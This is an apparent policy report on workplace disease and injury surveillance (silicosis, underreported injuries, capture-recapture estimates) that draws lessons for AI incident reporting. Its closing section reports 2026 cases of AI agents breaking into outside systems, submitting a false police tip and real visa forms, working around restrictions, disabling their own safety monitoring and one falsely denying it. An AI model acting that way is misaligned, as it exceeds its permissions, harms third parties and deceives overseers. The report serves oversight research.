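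Screening also finds far more cases. At the company where California's first patient had worked, tests of 43 current employees found five more cases, or 12%. Queensland had found 98 cases among 799 workers by early 2019, also 12%, and later 238 among 1,053, or 23%. Edwards (2019), in *Accelerated Silicosis*, reports that nearly all of the first 99 Queensland cases had no symptoms, so a system that relied on doctor visits would have missed them.

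*Silicosis among Workers Fabricating Engineered Stone (“Quartz”) Countertops in California* (Heinzerling, 2026) gives the latest Queensland figure as over 25%. If the same share of the roughly 100,000 US countertop workers had silicosis, that would be about 25,000 people. The true number could be quite different, because US shops may have had more or less dust, but it is probably much higher than the number of cases states have found.

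The choice of test also matters. Edwards estimates that chest X-rays missed well over 10% of cases in Queensland. X-rays can also give false positives. In Texas, 12 workers met NIOSH's surveillance definition, but CT scans, which show the lungs in more detail, confirmed silicosis in only four.

The US silica standard requires employers to test exposed workers, but the duty covers only current employees, and many employers ignore it. California's health department analysed 58 inspections from 2024 and found that only 9% of the workers interviewed had received a medical evaluation.

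California has improved its passive system by adding sources. One is electronic case reporting, in which software sends the health department a report when a silicosis diagnosis appears in a patient's medical record. *Notes from the Field* describes its first months, when it produced reports on 41 people, only nine of whom had also appeared in other sources. Medical records later supported the diagnosis in 35 of the 41, and at least seven of those 35 patients had worked on engineered stone countertops.

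Better detection makes the trend harder to interpret. Health department slides show annual engineered-stone cases rising from two in 2021 to 106 in 2024 (Cummings, 2025). Electronic reporting began during that period, and doctors became more aware of the disease. Noth and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the cumulative total and projected nearly 900 cases by the end of 2026. The curve put the total at about 650 by the end of June, but the state had counted 592. Late reports could narrow the gap. Still, the curve partly reflects California's efforts to find cases, so it is a poor guide to how fast the disease is growing.

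An AI surveillance centre could do active surveillance by examining logs from a sample of workplaces that use a product, whether or not anyone there has complained. This might find failures that workers don't notice, as the Queensland tests found silicosis in people who felt well. The centre would need a right of access like the one NIOSH has for its workplace evaluations.

### Australia's ban and California's handling rules

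On the same day in December 2023, Australian officials agreed to ban engineered stone, while California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board approved emergency rules on how to cut it.

Australia's ban took effect in July 2024 and covers products containing more than 1% crystalline silica. It was the first such ban in the world and came 15 years after the first reported cases (Ramkissoon, Gaskin and colleagues, 2024, *From Engineered Stone Slab to Silicosis*). According to Noth and colleagues, Australia had found that enforcing handling rules was ineffective, and safer products replaced the stone without reported job losses. The ban is too recent to have had much effect on the number of cases, because workers exposed before 2024 can still develop the disease.

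California's emergency rules took effect on December 29, 2023. Until then, KQED reported, employers had to monitor silica levels before taking protective steps. The new rules require wet cutting and high-grade respirators for the dustiest tasks, whatever the measured level. They also ban dry sweeping, and inspectors can shut down a shop immediately if workers are in imminent danger. The board voted to make the rules permanent in December 2024, but Bloomberg Government's *California Board Makes 'Engineered Stone' Safety Rule Permanent* (2024) reported that preliminary data presented at the hearing raised doubts about whether wet cutting was enough.

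### Can workshops handle the stone safely?

The industry mainly argues that careless cutting causes the disease and that the answer is to enforce good practice. Seyfarth (2023), a law firm that represents employers, wrote that studies and testimony had linked every California case to shops that didn't rely exclusively on wet methods. The British cases fit this argument, since all eight patients had cut the stone dry.

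But wet cutting often leaves too much dust in the air. Noth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Georgia shops, where 51% of 63 workers who used only wet methods had exposures at or above the federal limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, with a highest reading of 370. In California, 23 of 51 patients said they regularly used water to control dust, though they may not have used it for every task.

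Good respirators could make up much of the difference. California requires a type that should cut the dust workers breathe by a factor of 1,000 if it fits and they wear it properly. Even the worst Georgia reading would then be far below the limit. Noth and colleagues reply that respirators are uncomfortable over a long shift and that workers say they have trouble seeing when they cut wet stone in a full face mask. They also argue that a limit based on the weight of dust overlooks extremely small particles, which weigh almost nothing. The second argument is less certain because scientists don't yet know exactly how much disease a given amount of engineered-stone dust causes.

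Between December 2023 and February 2026, Cal/OSHA completed inspections at 127 shops. It cited 120 (94%) for safety violations and ordered 25 to stop all or part of their work because of an imminent silica hazard. In the 2024 inspections that the health department analysed, 55% of shops had no engineering controls, such as water-fed tools or ventilation, and 36% didn't use respirators. Inspectors may have visited the most suspicious shops first, so the violation rate for the whole industry may be lower than 94%. But even a much lower rate would mean that hundreds of shops were breaking the rules.

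Cal/OSHA had also visited only about a tenth of the state's shops. At that pace, it would need more than 20 years to visit them all. A well-equipped shop might be able to cut engineered stone safely, but California has no practical way to make sure that more than 1,300 shops do so.

Many proposed safeguards for AI are also handling rules, such as that employers should check a system's output or limit its permissions. These rules would depend on very many workplaces following them every day. If reports show that most workplaces don't, a surveillance centre would have good reason to ask the developer to change the product.

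### The debate in 2026

Heinzerling reports that by the end of June 2026, 65 of California's 592 patients had received lung transplants and 31 had died. In December 2025, an association of occupational doctors petitioned the standards board to prohibit the cutting and installation of engineered stone with more than 1% crystalline silica. Richinelli (2026), in *California Standards Board Votes to Begin Engineered Stone Rulemaking*, reports that the board voted 3–0 in May to begin rulemaking but did not impose an immediate ban.

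Cal/OSHA held a public meeting in July, and Product Law Perspective (2026) advised manufacturers and suppliers to use the consultation to put their objections on record. The agency published a draft in September and a revised one in October, with comments due by October 30 (Cal/OSHA, *Emergency Rulemaking to Prohibit the Fabrication of Engineered Stone Countertops*, 2026).

A limit on silica content is harder to evade than a rule that names one substance, such as California's diacetyl rule. The limit would also cover a new engineered product with the same hazard, but not necessarily natural quartzite, which can contain more than 90% crystalline silica. The board therefore asked a scientific subcommittee whether workers could safely cut engineered stone and high-silica natural stone, according to UCLA ERC (2026).

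California's workplace regulator also has less power than Australia's government, because it can ban work on the stone but not its import or sale. Noth and colleagues warn that some shops may go underground if customers can still buy the stone. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for a nationwide ban on the manufacture, import, sale and installation of high-silica engineered stone. KQED's *Largest U.S. Doctors’ Group Supports Banning Countertop Material* (2026) reports that California doctors hope the policy will lead to stricter regulation.

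## US employer injury records and the cases they miss

Many Californian employers ignored their duty to test stone workers' lungs. The main US statistics on workplace injuries depend on employers fulfilling a similar but much wider duty to keep their own injury records. Researchers have repeatedly compared those records with other sources, providing good evidence that many cases go missing and some evidence about where they go missing.

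### From an injury to a national rate

Employers with more than ten workers generally have to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. A case belongs on the log if it needs more than first aid or leads to lost consciousness, restricted work, a job transfer or time off.

If a warehouse worker cuts her hand and needs stitches, the injury goes on her employer's log, though the employer can leave it off if she needs only a plaster. If she misses at least one day after the day of the accident, the employer should record it as a "days away from work" case, the type on which the government has traditionally collected the most detail.

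Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of workplaces to report what is in their injury logs. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) puts the sample at about 165,000 private workplaces. BLS then weights the answers, so if one sampled bakery represents 20 similar bakeries, its three injuries count as 60. The survey leaves out the self-employed, private households and farms with fewer than 11 employees.

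The survey's 2024 rate was 2.3 cases per 100 workers in private industry, a 20-year low according to *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low, 2026 BLS Report Reveals* (Mehta, 2026). OSHA also collects some logs electronically, and its *2024 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary* covers nearly 1.5 million cases from over 390,000 workplaces. But these data aren't an independent check on the survey, because an injury that was never logged is missing from both.

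### Where a case can be lost

Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, use an Australian team's model to trace how cases are lost. The model treats each step between an injury and the statistics as a "filter" that stops some cases. Five filters that each let through 80% of cases would together let through only 33%.

A hotel cleaner whose shoulder starts to hurt after months of lifting mattresses first has to notice that she is injured and not just tired. Noticing is easy with a cut and much harder with a disease that develops slowly.

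Then somebody has to connect the pain with her job. She may blame her age, and her doctor may not ask what she does for a living. Azaroff and colleagues cite a review of 67 asthma patients' charts in Massachusetts that identified 14 cases as work-related. Doctors had asked only two of these patients about their jobs, and nobody had reported any of the 14 cases to SENSOR.

If she does suspect the mattresses, she has to decide whether to tell her supervisor. In one study of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, more than 85% had work-related injuries or illnesses, and 30% had lost time or had their duties restricted because of them. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem.

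That study is small, but other studies support its finding. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 20% comes from a study that asked carpentry apprentices about reporting any injury to management. The 91% is the share of nursing home workers with back pain who hadn't claimed workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Among Las Vegas hotel cleaners in pain, 67% hadn't told management.

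Injuries can also go unrecorded when workers don't see a doctor, because medical treatment can make a case recordable. Of 790 low-wage and immigrant workers surveyed in Chicago, 30% could not take a day off, paid or unpaid, without risking dismissal. Some companies treat injuries on site with ice, splints and exercises that count as first aid, which keeps the cases off the log.

Finally, someone has to record the case correctly. At one plastics plant, the human resources manager logged only injuries that required a hospital stay, cost more than $200 or took three doctor's appointments. Managers at a baseball cap factory added new injuries to the entries for old ones. Even at large semiconductor companies known for careful records, the logs contained only 61 of the 101 cases that met the criteria.

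In 1987 inspectors found that manufacturers had undercounted all cases by about 10% but those involving lost workdays by 25%, and a 1998 study found a similar gap. This doesn't quite fit the Australian team's expectation that the cases passing each filter would be fewer and more severe. Employers may have been recording serious injuries as milder ones, which would leave the total nearly right while making the workplace look safer than it was.

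Reports about AI would pass through similar filters. A clerk has to notice a wrong figure in a customer's file, suspect that the AI agent caused it rather than a colleague, and tell a manager who may have chosen the agent. If the manager has the file corrected without recording the error, the report goes no further.

### Incentives and the ban on retaliation

Employers often benefit from a low injury count. Compensation claims can raise their insurance premiums, and in construction a poor claims record can make it harder to win contracts. OSHA has at times targeted its inspections at companies with high recorded rates. Some companies also tie managers' bonuses and promotions to low injury rates, or give workers money or prizes for going without a reported injury.

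Workers who report an injury may lose overtime, a promotion or their job. The risk is greatest for temporary workers and immigrants. An agency can punish a temporary worker by no longer offering them work.

In *Hidden Tragedy* (2008), the record of a hearing before the House Committee on Education and Labor, the committee's chairman, George Miller, described steelworkers who kept injured hands in their pockets so that managers wouldn't see them. He also cited newspaper reports of a poultry plant that claimed a perfect safety record while serious injuries to its workers were missing from the company's logs. The senior Republican, Howard McKeon, warned against drawing broad conclusions from examples that nobody had fully investigated.

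Surveys offer some evidence that punishment discourages injury reporting. In a study of carpentry apprentices that Kyung and colleagues review, apprentices reported less where employers disciplined injured workers. The evidence on rewards for avoiding injury is less clear, because the review lists them among the factors that were associated with more reporting in that study.

Section 11(c) of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report injuries, but the protection has serious gaps. A worker has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can't sue under the Act if the department decides not to take the employer to court. It is also hard to prove that a manager gave an overtime shift to somebody else as retaliation. Azaroff and colleagues cite a Texas survey in which most workers with a recognised occupational disease had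 not claimed compensation, often because they feared consequences at work. Of those who had claimed, 44% had experienced retaliation or worried about it.

### The Michigan matching study

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many cases the national survey misses by matching people in the survey's Michigan data with people in the state's workers' compensation files. The researchers matched the records in a locked room at BLS, using injuries and illnesses from 1999 to 2001 that had kept someone off work for more than seven days. The table gives yearly averages, after weighting.

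| | In the compensation files | Not in the compensation files |
|---|---|---|
| In the BLS survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
| Not in the BLS survey | 48,579 | unknown |

The two sources together held 79,379 cases. The survey had 30,800 of them, or 39%, so it missed 61%. The share it missed may be higher, because the team counted doubtful matches as matches.

Rosenman and colleagues also compared totals company by company, using five databases and including less serious cases. This time the survey captured about 74% of cases. But they had no names, so they had to assume that a company's cases in different databases involved the same people. If a factory reported ten injuries to the survey and ten different ones to the compensation system, they would have counted none as missing.

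The company comparison also found employers that had reported no cases to the survey. Compensation files alone contained a weighted total of more than 35,000 cases a year from these companies.

The study's best-known figure is its estimate that Michigan had 869,034 work-related injuries and illnesses a year, three times the official 281,567. This estimate is less secure than the 61% because Rosenman and colleagues took the survey's capture rate for absences of more than a week and applied it to every recordable case. Nobody had checked whether the survey missed minor injuries as often as serious ones.

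Still, official counts miss even highly visible injuries. In Michigan Public's *Michigan work related injuries poorly documented* (2013), Rosenman compares the official estimate of 250 work-related amputations in the state with the more than 600 that researchers found from other records. Workers' failure to realise they were hurt is unlikely to explain that gap.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

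The empty cell in the Michigan table is for cases that neither source recorded. Researchers estimate the number of these cases with capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology. A biologist catches and marks some fish in a lake, releases them and later catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch gives an estimate of the share of all the lake's fish that were in the first catch.

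Suppose an employers' register holds 200 injuries and a hospital register holds 150, with 30 in both. The employers' register therefore contains 30 of the hospital's 150 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all other injuries, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total:

Estimated total = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two registers together contain 320 different injuries (200 + 150 − 30), so they missed an estimated 680.

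The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that being in one register doesn't change a case's chance of being in the other. It also assumes that every case has the same chance of entering a given register and that researchers match the records correctly.

The two sources of injury records are probably not independent. A worker who tells nobody about an injury is likely to be missing from both, and in some companies the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claims. Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the overlap in the example were 60 instead of 30, the formula would give a total of only 500.

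If being in one source makes a case less likely to be in the other, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high instead. Failing to recognise that "Bob" and "Robert" are the same patient has the same effect.

In Michigan, capture-recapture added about 15,700 cases a year that neither source had recorded, raising the share missed by the survey from 61% to 68%. Rosenman and colleagues calculated this separately for each workplace and type of injury, then added up the results. Applying the simple capture-recapture formula to the totals in the table would give about 140,000 cases instead of their 95,033, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers group the data.

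Boden and Ozonoff used the same approach for 1998 to 2001 in six other states. Assuming that the two sources recorded cases independently, they estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries and illnesses with enough lost time to qualify for compensation. They estimated that the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and that about 69,000 were in neither source.

They then tested what would happen if the sources were not independent. The table shows the share of cases the survey caught at different odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the sources are independent. At 5, the odds of being in the compensation files are five times as high for a case in the survey as for a case not in it.

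| State | Odds ratio 1 | Odds ratio 3 | Odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oregon | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Washington | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 43% | 37% |

With an odds ratio of 5, the number missed by the survey rises from almost 340,000 to more than 610,000. The researchers could not tell which ratio was right without a third source or further assumptions.

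The differences between states are also odd, because the survey uses the same rules in every state. Boden and Ozonoff therefore declined to estimate a national figure.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics responded

After the early studies and the 2008 hearing, Congress funded the Bureau of Labor Statistics to investigate its own survey. The bureau's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* (2014) reports that critics estimated the survey missed 20% to 70% of cases, while other research had found only a small undercount.

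Some of the apparent gap comes from differences between the rules for workers' compensation and the rules for the log. A worker who is burned while heating up her own lunch may qualify for compensation in some states, though the injury doesn't belong on the log, while an injury from horseplay belongs on the log but may not qualify for compensation. In some instances, researchers could try to match at most about a quarter of the survey's cases, because the rest had no details or involved too little time off.

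BLS also gave a reason why capture-recapture might instead underestimate the missing cases. In interviews, some employers seemed to be filling in their logs by following workers' compensation rules, which would make the two sources too similar.

Later research in Washington State helps to separate real omissions from differences in the rules. Gunter (2016), in *An update on SOII undercount research activities*, reports that the survey included only about 70% of the compensation claims that should have been in it between 2002 and 2011. State researchers then asked 103 workplaces about 171 claims that seemed to be missing from the 2012 survey:

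- 45% were missing because the employer's log was wrong.
- 15% were missing because the employer made a mistake when answering the survey.
- 35% came from differences between the two systems, such as an injury that qualified for compensation but that the employer did not consider a recordable case with days away from work.

If these proportions also applied to the earlier claims, differences in definitions would explain about a third of the 30% gap, leaving roughly 20% as real omissions. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the workplaces to find reasons for such gaps rather than to represent the whole state. It also leaves out injuries for which nobody claimed compensation.

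Many of the mistakes seem to come more from confusion than from attempts to hide injuries. Employers in four states often counted missed shifts instead of calendar days. Many also left temporary workers' injuries off their logs, though the company that supervises those workers each day is supposed to record them.

By 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had accepted that its injury and illness survey missed some cases. But *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research* says that the bureau's studies could not determine the main cause of the undercount, and that estimates of its size vary dramatically with the method.

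Recent research still relies on old estimates. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* uses California data up to 2019, but its figure for the share of the state's lost-time injuries that workers' compensation captures, about 75%, comes from a study of 2007 and 2008. The paper describes the survey as comparably complete.

This makes the record low of 2024 hard to interpret. The sharp fall in official injury rates in the 1990s raised a similar question. Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that insecure jobs and a growing population of vulnerable immigrant workers probably caused part of that fall by reducing the reporting of injuries. Work may well have become safer too, but the employers' logs can't show how much of the decline was real.

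### Asking workers directly

BLS has also tried collecting injury data from households instead of employers. *Overview of the Results of the Household Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Pilot* (Yu and Monaco, 2020) describes a telephone survey with 3,819 interviews completed between August 2017 and July 2018.

Interviewers first asked people whether they had had any work-related injury or illness in the past 12 months, and 339 said yes. They then read examples to everyone else, and another 417 said yes, which more than doubled the number of reports. A form for reporting AI incidents could likewise list a few concrete failures, such as an agent deleting a file or sending a message that nobody had approved.

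Reports were easier to collect than to classify. Two experienced BLS coders read the descriptions and agreed that 145 of the 756 cases met OSHA's recording criteria. They disagreed about another 24% of cases, and many descriptions didn't contain enough information to decide. The response rate was 14.4%, and people who reported an injury were about three times as likely as others to hang up before the end.

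BLS concluded that a survey of workers could complement the employer survey but was unlikely to produce comparable rates. Comparable rates matter less for early warning. An interviewer who hears about an unusual injury can ask more questions, as SENSOR's staff do when a doctor's report is incomplete.

### Severe injuries and reluctant doctors

Since 2015 employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours about any work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. They must report deaths within eight hours. These reports are closer to sentinel surveillance than the annual survey is, because OSHA can respond to a single case.

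Employers under federal OSHA submitted 9,034 severe injury reports in 2024, including 2,426 amputations, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). Federal OSHA covers about half of US workers, while states such as Michigan run their own programmes.

A rough comparison suggests that many employers don't comply. Michigan has about 3% of US workers, and researchers there found more than 600 amputations. At that rate, the workforce under federal OSHA would have had about 10,000 amputations, four times the number reported. Michigan has more manufacturing than most states and its figure is over ten years old, so 10,000 is probably too high. But even if the true number were 5,000, employers would have reported only about half.

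Doctors are no more reliable when the law requires them to report. Azaroff and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.7% of about 30,000 Michigan physicians who had to report occupational illness did so. Most had never heard of the forms or had never sent one. In Massachusetts, reports of carpal tunnel syndrome rose after the state mailed doctors a reminder and then declined, a pattern similar to the reporter fatigue that THOR's researchers describe.

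Dutch experience suggests that removing compensation from the process isn't enough to fix this. The Netherlands has no special insurance for occupational disease, so a doctor's report doesn't decide who gets paid. Yet only 690 occupational physicians reported any cases in 2024, according to EUROGIP's *Netherlands* (2025). They reported 2,583 new cases, an average of fewer than four each, in a country with more than nine million workers. Cases rose slightly that year, but the number of reporting doctors rose by 17%, so the increase may reflect more reporting rather than more disease.

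### Why underreporting hurts counting more than warning

Suppose a hazard causes 1,000 injuries a year and each injury has a 5% chance of being reported. The surveillance centre would receive about 50 reports, but it couldn't estimate the total number of injuries from them without knowing the reporting rate. As with THOR's trends, any change in that rate would look like a change in the hazard.

Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between industries. Rosenman and colleagues estimated that the survey caught 59% of long absences in Michigan's wholesale trade but only 10% in transport, communications and electricity. An official comparing the two with the survey would underestimate long absences in the second group, relative to wholesale trade, by a factor of almost six.

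A warning needs far fewer reports. If each event independently has a 5% chance of being reported, the first report comes on average with the 20th event (1 ÷ 0.05). The chance of at least one report after *n* events is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives a 64% chance of at least one report after 20 events and 95% after 60. A system that misses 19 cases out of 20 can therefore give early warning of a hazard that will injure thousands, provided it passes the report on quickly. *Evaluating Oregon's occupational public health surveillance system* (Yang, Weston and colleagues, 2020) found that the state's occupational health statistics ran two to three years late. By then, a hazard that injures 1,000 people a year would have hurt thousands.

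Because most events go unreported, the centre receives its first report after an average of 20 events. That delay may be acceptable for mild rashes, but not for deaths. If the centre waits for three reports before it acts, the average rises to 60 events.

The reasoning fails if the unreported injuries are concentrated in particular workplaces. Suppose 100 workplaces have ten injuries each. Workers in five of them report every injury, and workers in the other 95 are too frightened to report any. The average chance that an injury is reported is still 5%, but the centre will never hear from those 95 workplaces, however many people are hurt there.

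How much this matters depends on the cause. If all 100 workplaces use the same dangerous solvent, or the same faulty AI model, reports from the other five could protect everyone. If the cause is a broken fan in one factory, or an AI agent that one employer has given too many permissions, those reports won't help. The centre would have to look for such problems itself, and it could start with large workplaces that report nothing year after year.

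## AI agent incidents of 2026 and the official reporting rules

US employers have detailed rules about which injuries to log, yet many cases still go unrecorded. Governments have only recently begun to write similar rules for AI. Several incidents in 2026 show which events governments would learn about under those rules and which they would not. In each incident, an AI agent did something its developer had not intended, usually on someone else's computer system.

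### What the agents did

On June 19 an OpenAI agent breached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare site, which the agency Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of some program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

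In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Early reports had made the event sound small; the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, from the end of July, mentions two agents.

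The news led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. A fourth case, from January, was found in August in transcripts the search had missed. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

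In October, Anthropic published a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their effect on the outside world as minimal. Two of the cases involved forms on government websites.

- **The police tip.** On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it.
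- **The visa applications.** Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", where a model that can't finish a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping.

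OpenAI has also started publishing cases of what it calls "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Fortune mentions six reports in September. A later Fortune article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, put the total at 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June. The total can't show how often the company's agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and there is no denominator.

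### How long it took for anyone to hear

Each incident has three important dates: when it happened, when the developer found it, and when the people affected learned of it. "By" in this table marks the latest possible date.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | By September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 |
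| Medicare website | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | July | By about July 22 | By about July 22 |
| Police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 |

The dates for Hugging Face are those of OpenAI's public announcement, so OpenAI may have known and told Hugging Face sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one visa application to May and 19 to August. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the police tip to October 7.

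The Medicare breach is the best documented of the incidents. Services Australia heard about it 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and then at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

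Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, at a public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. A surveillance centre with staff on call for AI incidents could have saved most of those nine days, but not the 83 days before the email.

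The police tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and Anthropic told the police within a week or two of discovering it. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference.

### All of them came from developers' own work

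The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models, and Anthropic's cases came from evaluations and internal use. Because none of these incidents involved a customer using a finished product, they are weak evidence about deployed AI, which is what most workers would report on.

Agents under test may well be more likely to act like this. Developers often test hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, which Anthropic describes as standard practice. The agent that breached the Medicare site also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

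But developers found these cases in testing partly because that is where they looked. After discovering its fourth breach, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, mainly from security tests, other evaluations and training. It found no further case as serious as the first four, but a search like that can't detect an agent deleting files at a customer's office.

Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 are closer to ordinary office work. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. A worker who gives an agent a routine instruction could easily be the first person to see the result, but probably not if the agent misreports what it did.

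### Who on the receiving end could have reported first

At Hugging Face, the obvious people to report the incident were the company's security staff. Victims sometimes report first. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists breached companies, AI developers, independent researchers and government evaluators as the sources from which the public has learned about recent incidents.

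Services Australia runs a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but it learned of the breach from OpenAI. A record of the AI agent's visit may have been in the website's logs all summer. Even an analyst who noticed it would probably have taken it for the work of an ordinary hacker.

The Philadelphia police had the false tip for 81 days, and a person or a filter had already marked it as spam. That was a sensible response to one odd message, but it ended any chance of finding out where the message came from, much as a diagnosis of asthma delayed the discovery of popcorn workers' lung. At the State Department, one incomplete visa application would look as if the applicant had given up, but nineteen in a month might have looked suspicious if they were similar and the same person saw them all.

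People closer to the tests might also have noticed something unusual. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a firm involved in the evaluations, had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. It also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to review them. The office wrote that Anthropic's previous reply had not answered the question about unusual activity.

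Most of these possible reporters were running a website or reading tips from the public, not using AI, and had no way to know that an agent was involved. A reporting form that began by asking for the name of the AI product would exclude them. NIOSH's Health Hazard Evaluations avoid this problem by letting workers describe a concern without naming the substance responsible.

### The federal "control incident"

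US agencies changed how they define an AI incident during 2026. In May, two officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented two working definitions. Their *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction range from made-up facts to failures in critical infrastructure.

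In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency adopted a different idea. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such systems.) A control incident has three parts:

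- An agent takes a significant action.
- Neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take that action.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge.

A control incident can occur while an agent is in development, under evaluation or in use, even if nobody outside the organisation notices. An agent can also cause one without hacking, for example by sending unauthorised messages, moving money or operating machinery outside its limits.

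The guidance also covers near misses, which could have become control incidents but didn't. Suppose the model with the practice visa form had found the real form and filled it in, but the State Department's website had crashed before the model could submit it. The developer would have learned almost as much about the model as if the application had gone through.

The October definition is broader than the May one because it doesn't require harm. Police ignored the false tip, so it might not count as an incident if harm were required. But the October definition is also narrower because it excludes mistakes that don't break a control. If a hospital's summarising tool leaves a patient's allergies out of the notes, it has done its task badly without exceeding its permissions. This would be an AI-induced incident under the May definitions if the patient came to harm, but it isn't an incident under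 the October definition. A clerk or nurse would be the first to see this kind of failure.

The word "significant" is open to interpretation, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. They recommend that organisations write their own severity criteria and set up channels to receive reports from affected third parties. With such a channel, the Philadelphia police could have asked about a strange tip, if they had suspected an AI model and known which company to contact.

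The practices are voluntary, so a developer breaks no rule by keeping an incident to itself. But Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

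California has a binding rule, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. The law lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government bodies ways to check what the developers say.

SB 53 as enacted covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

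- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

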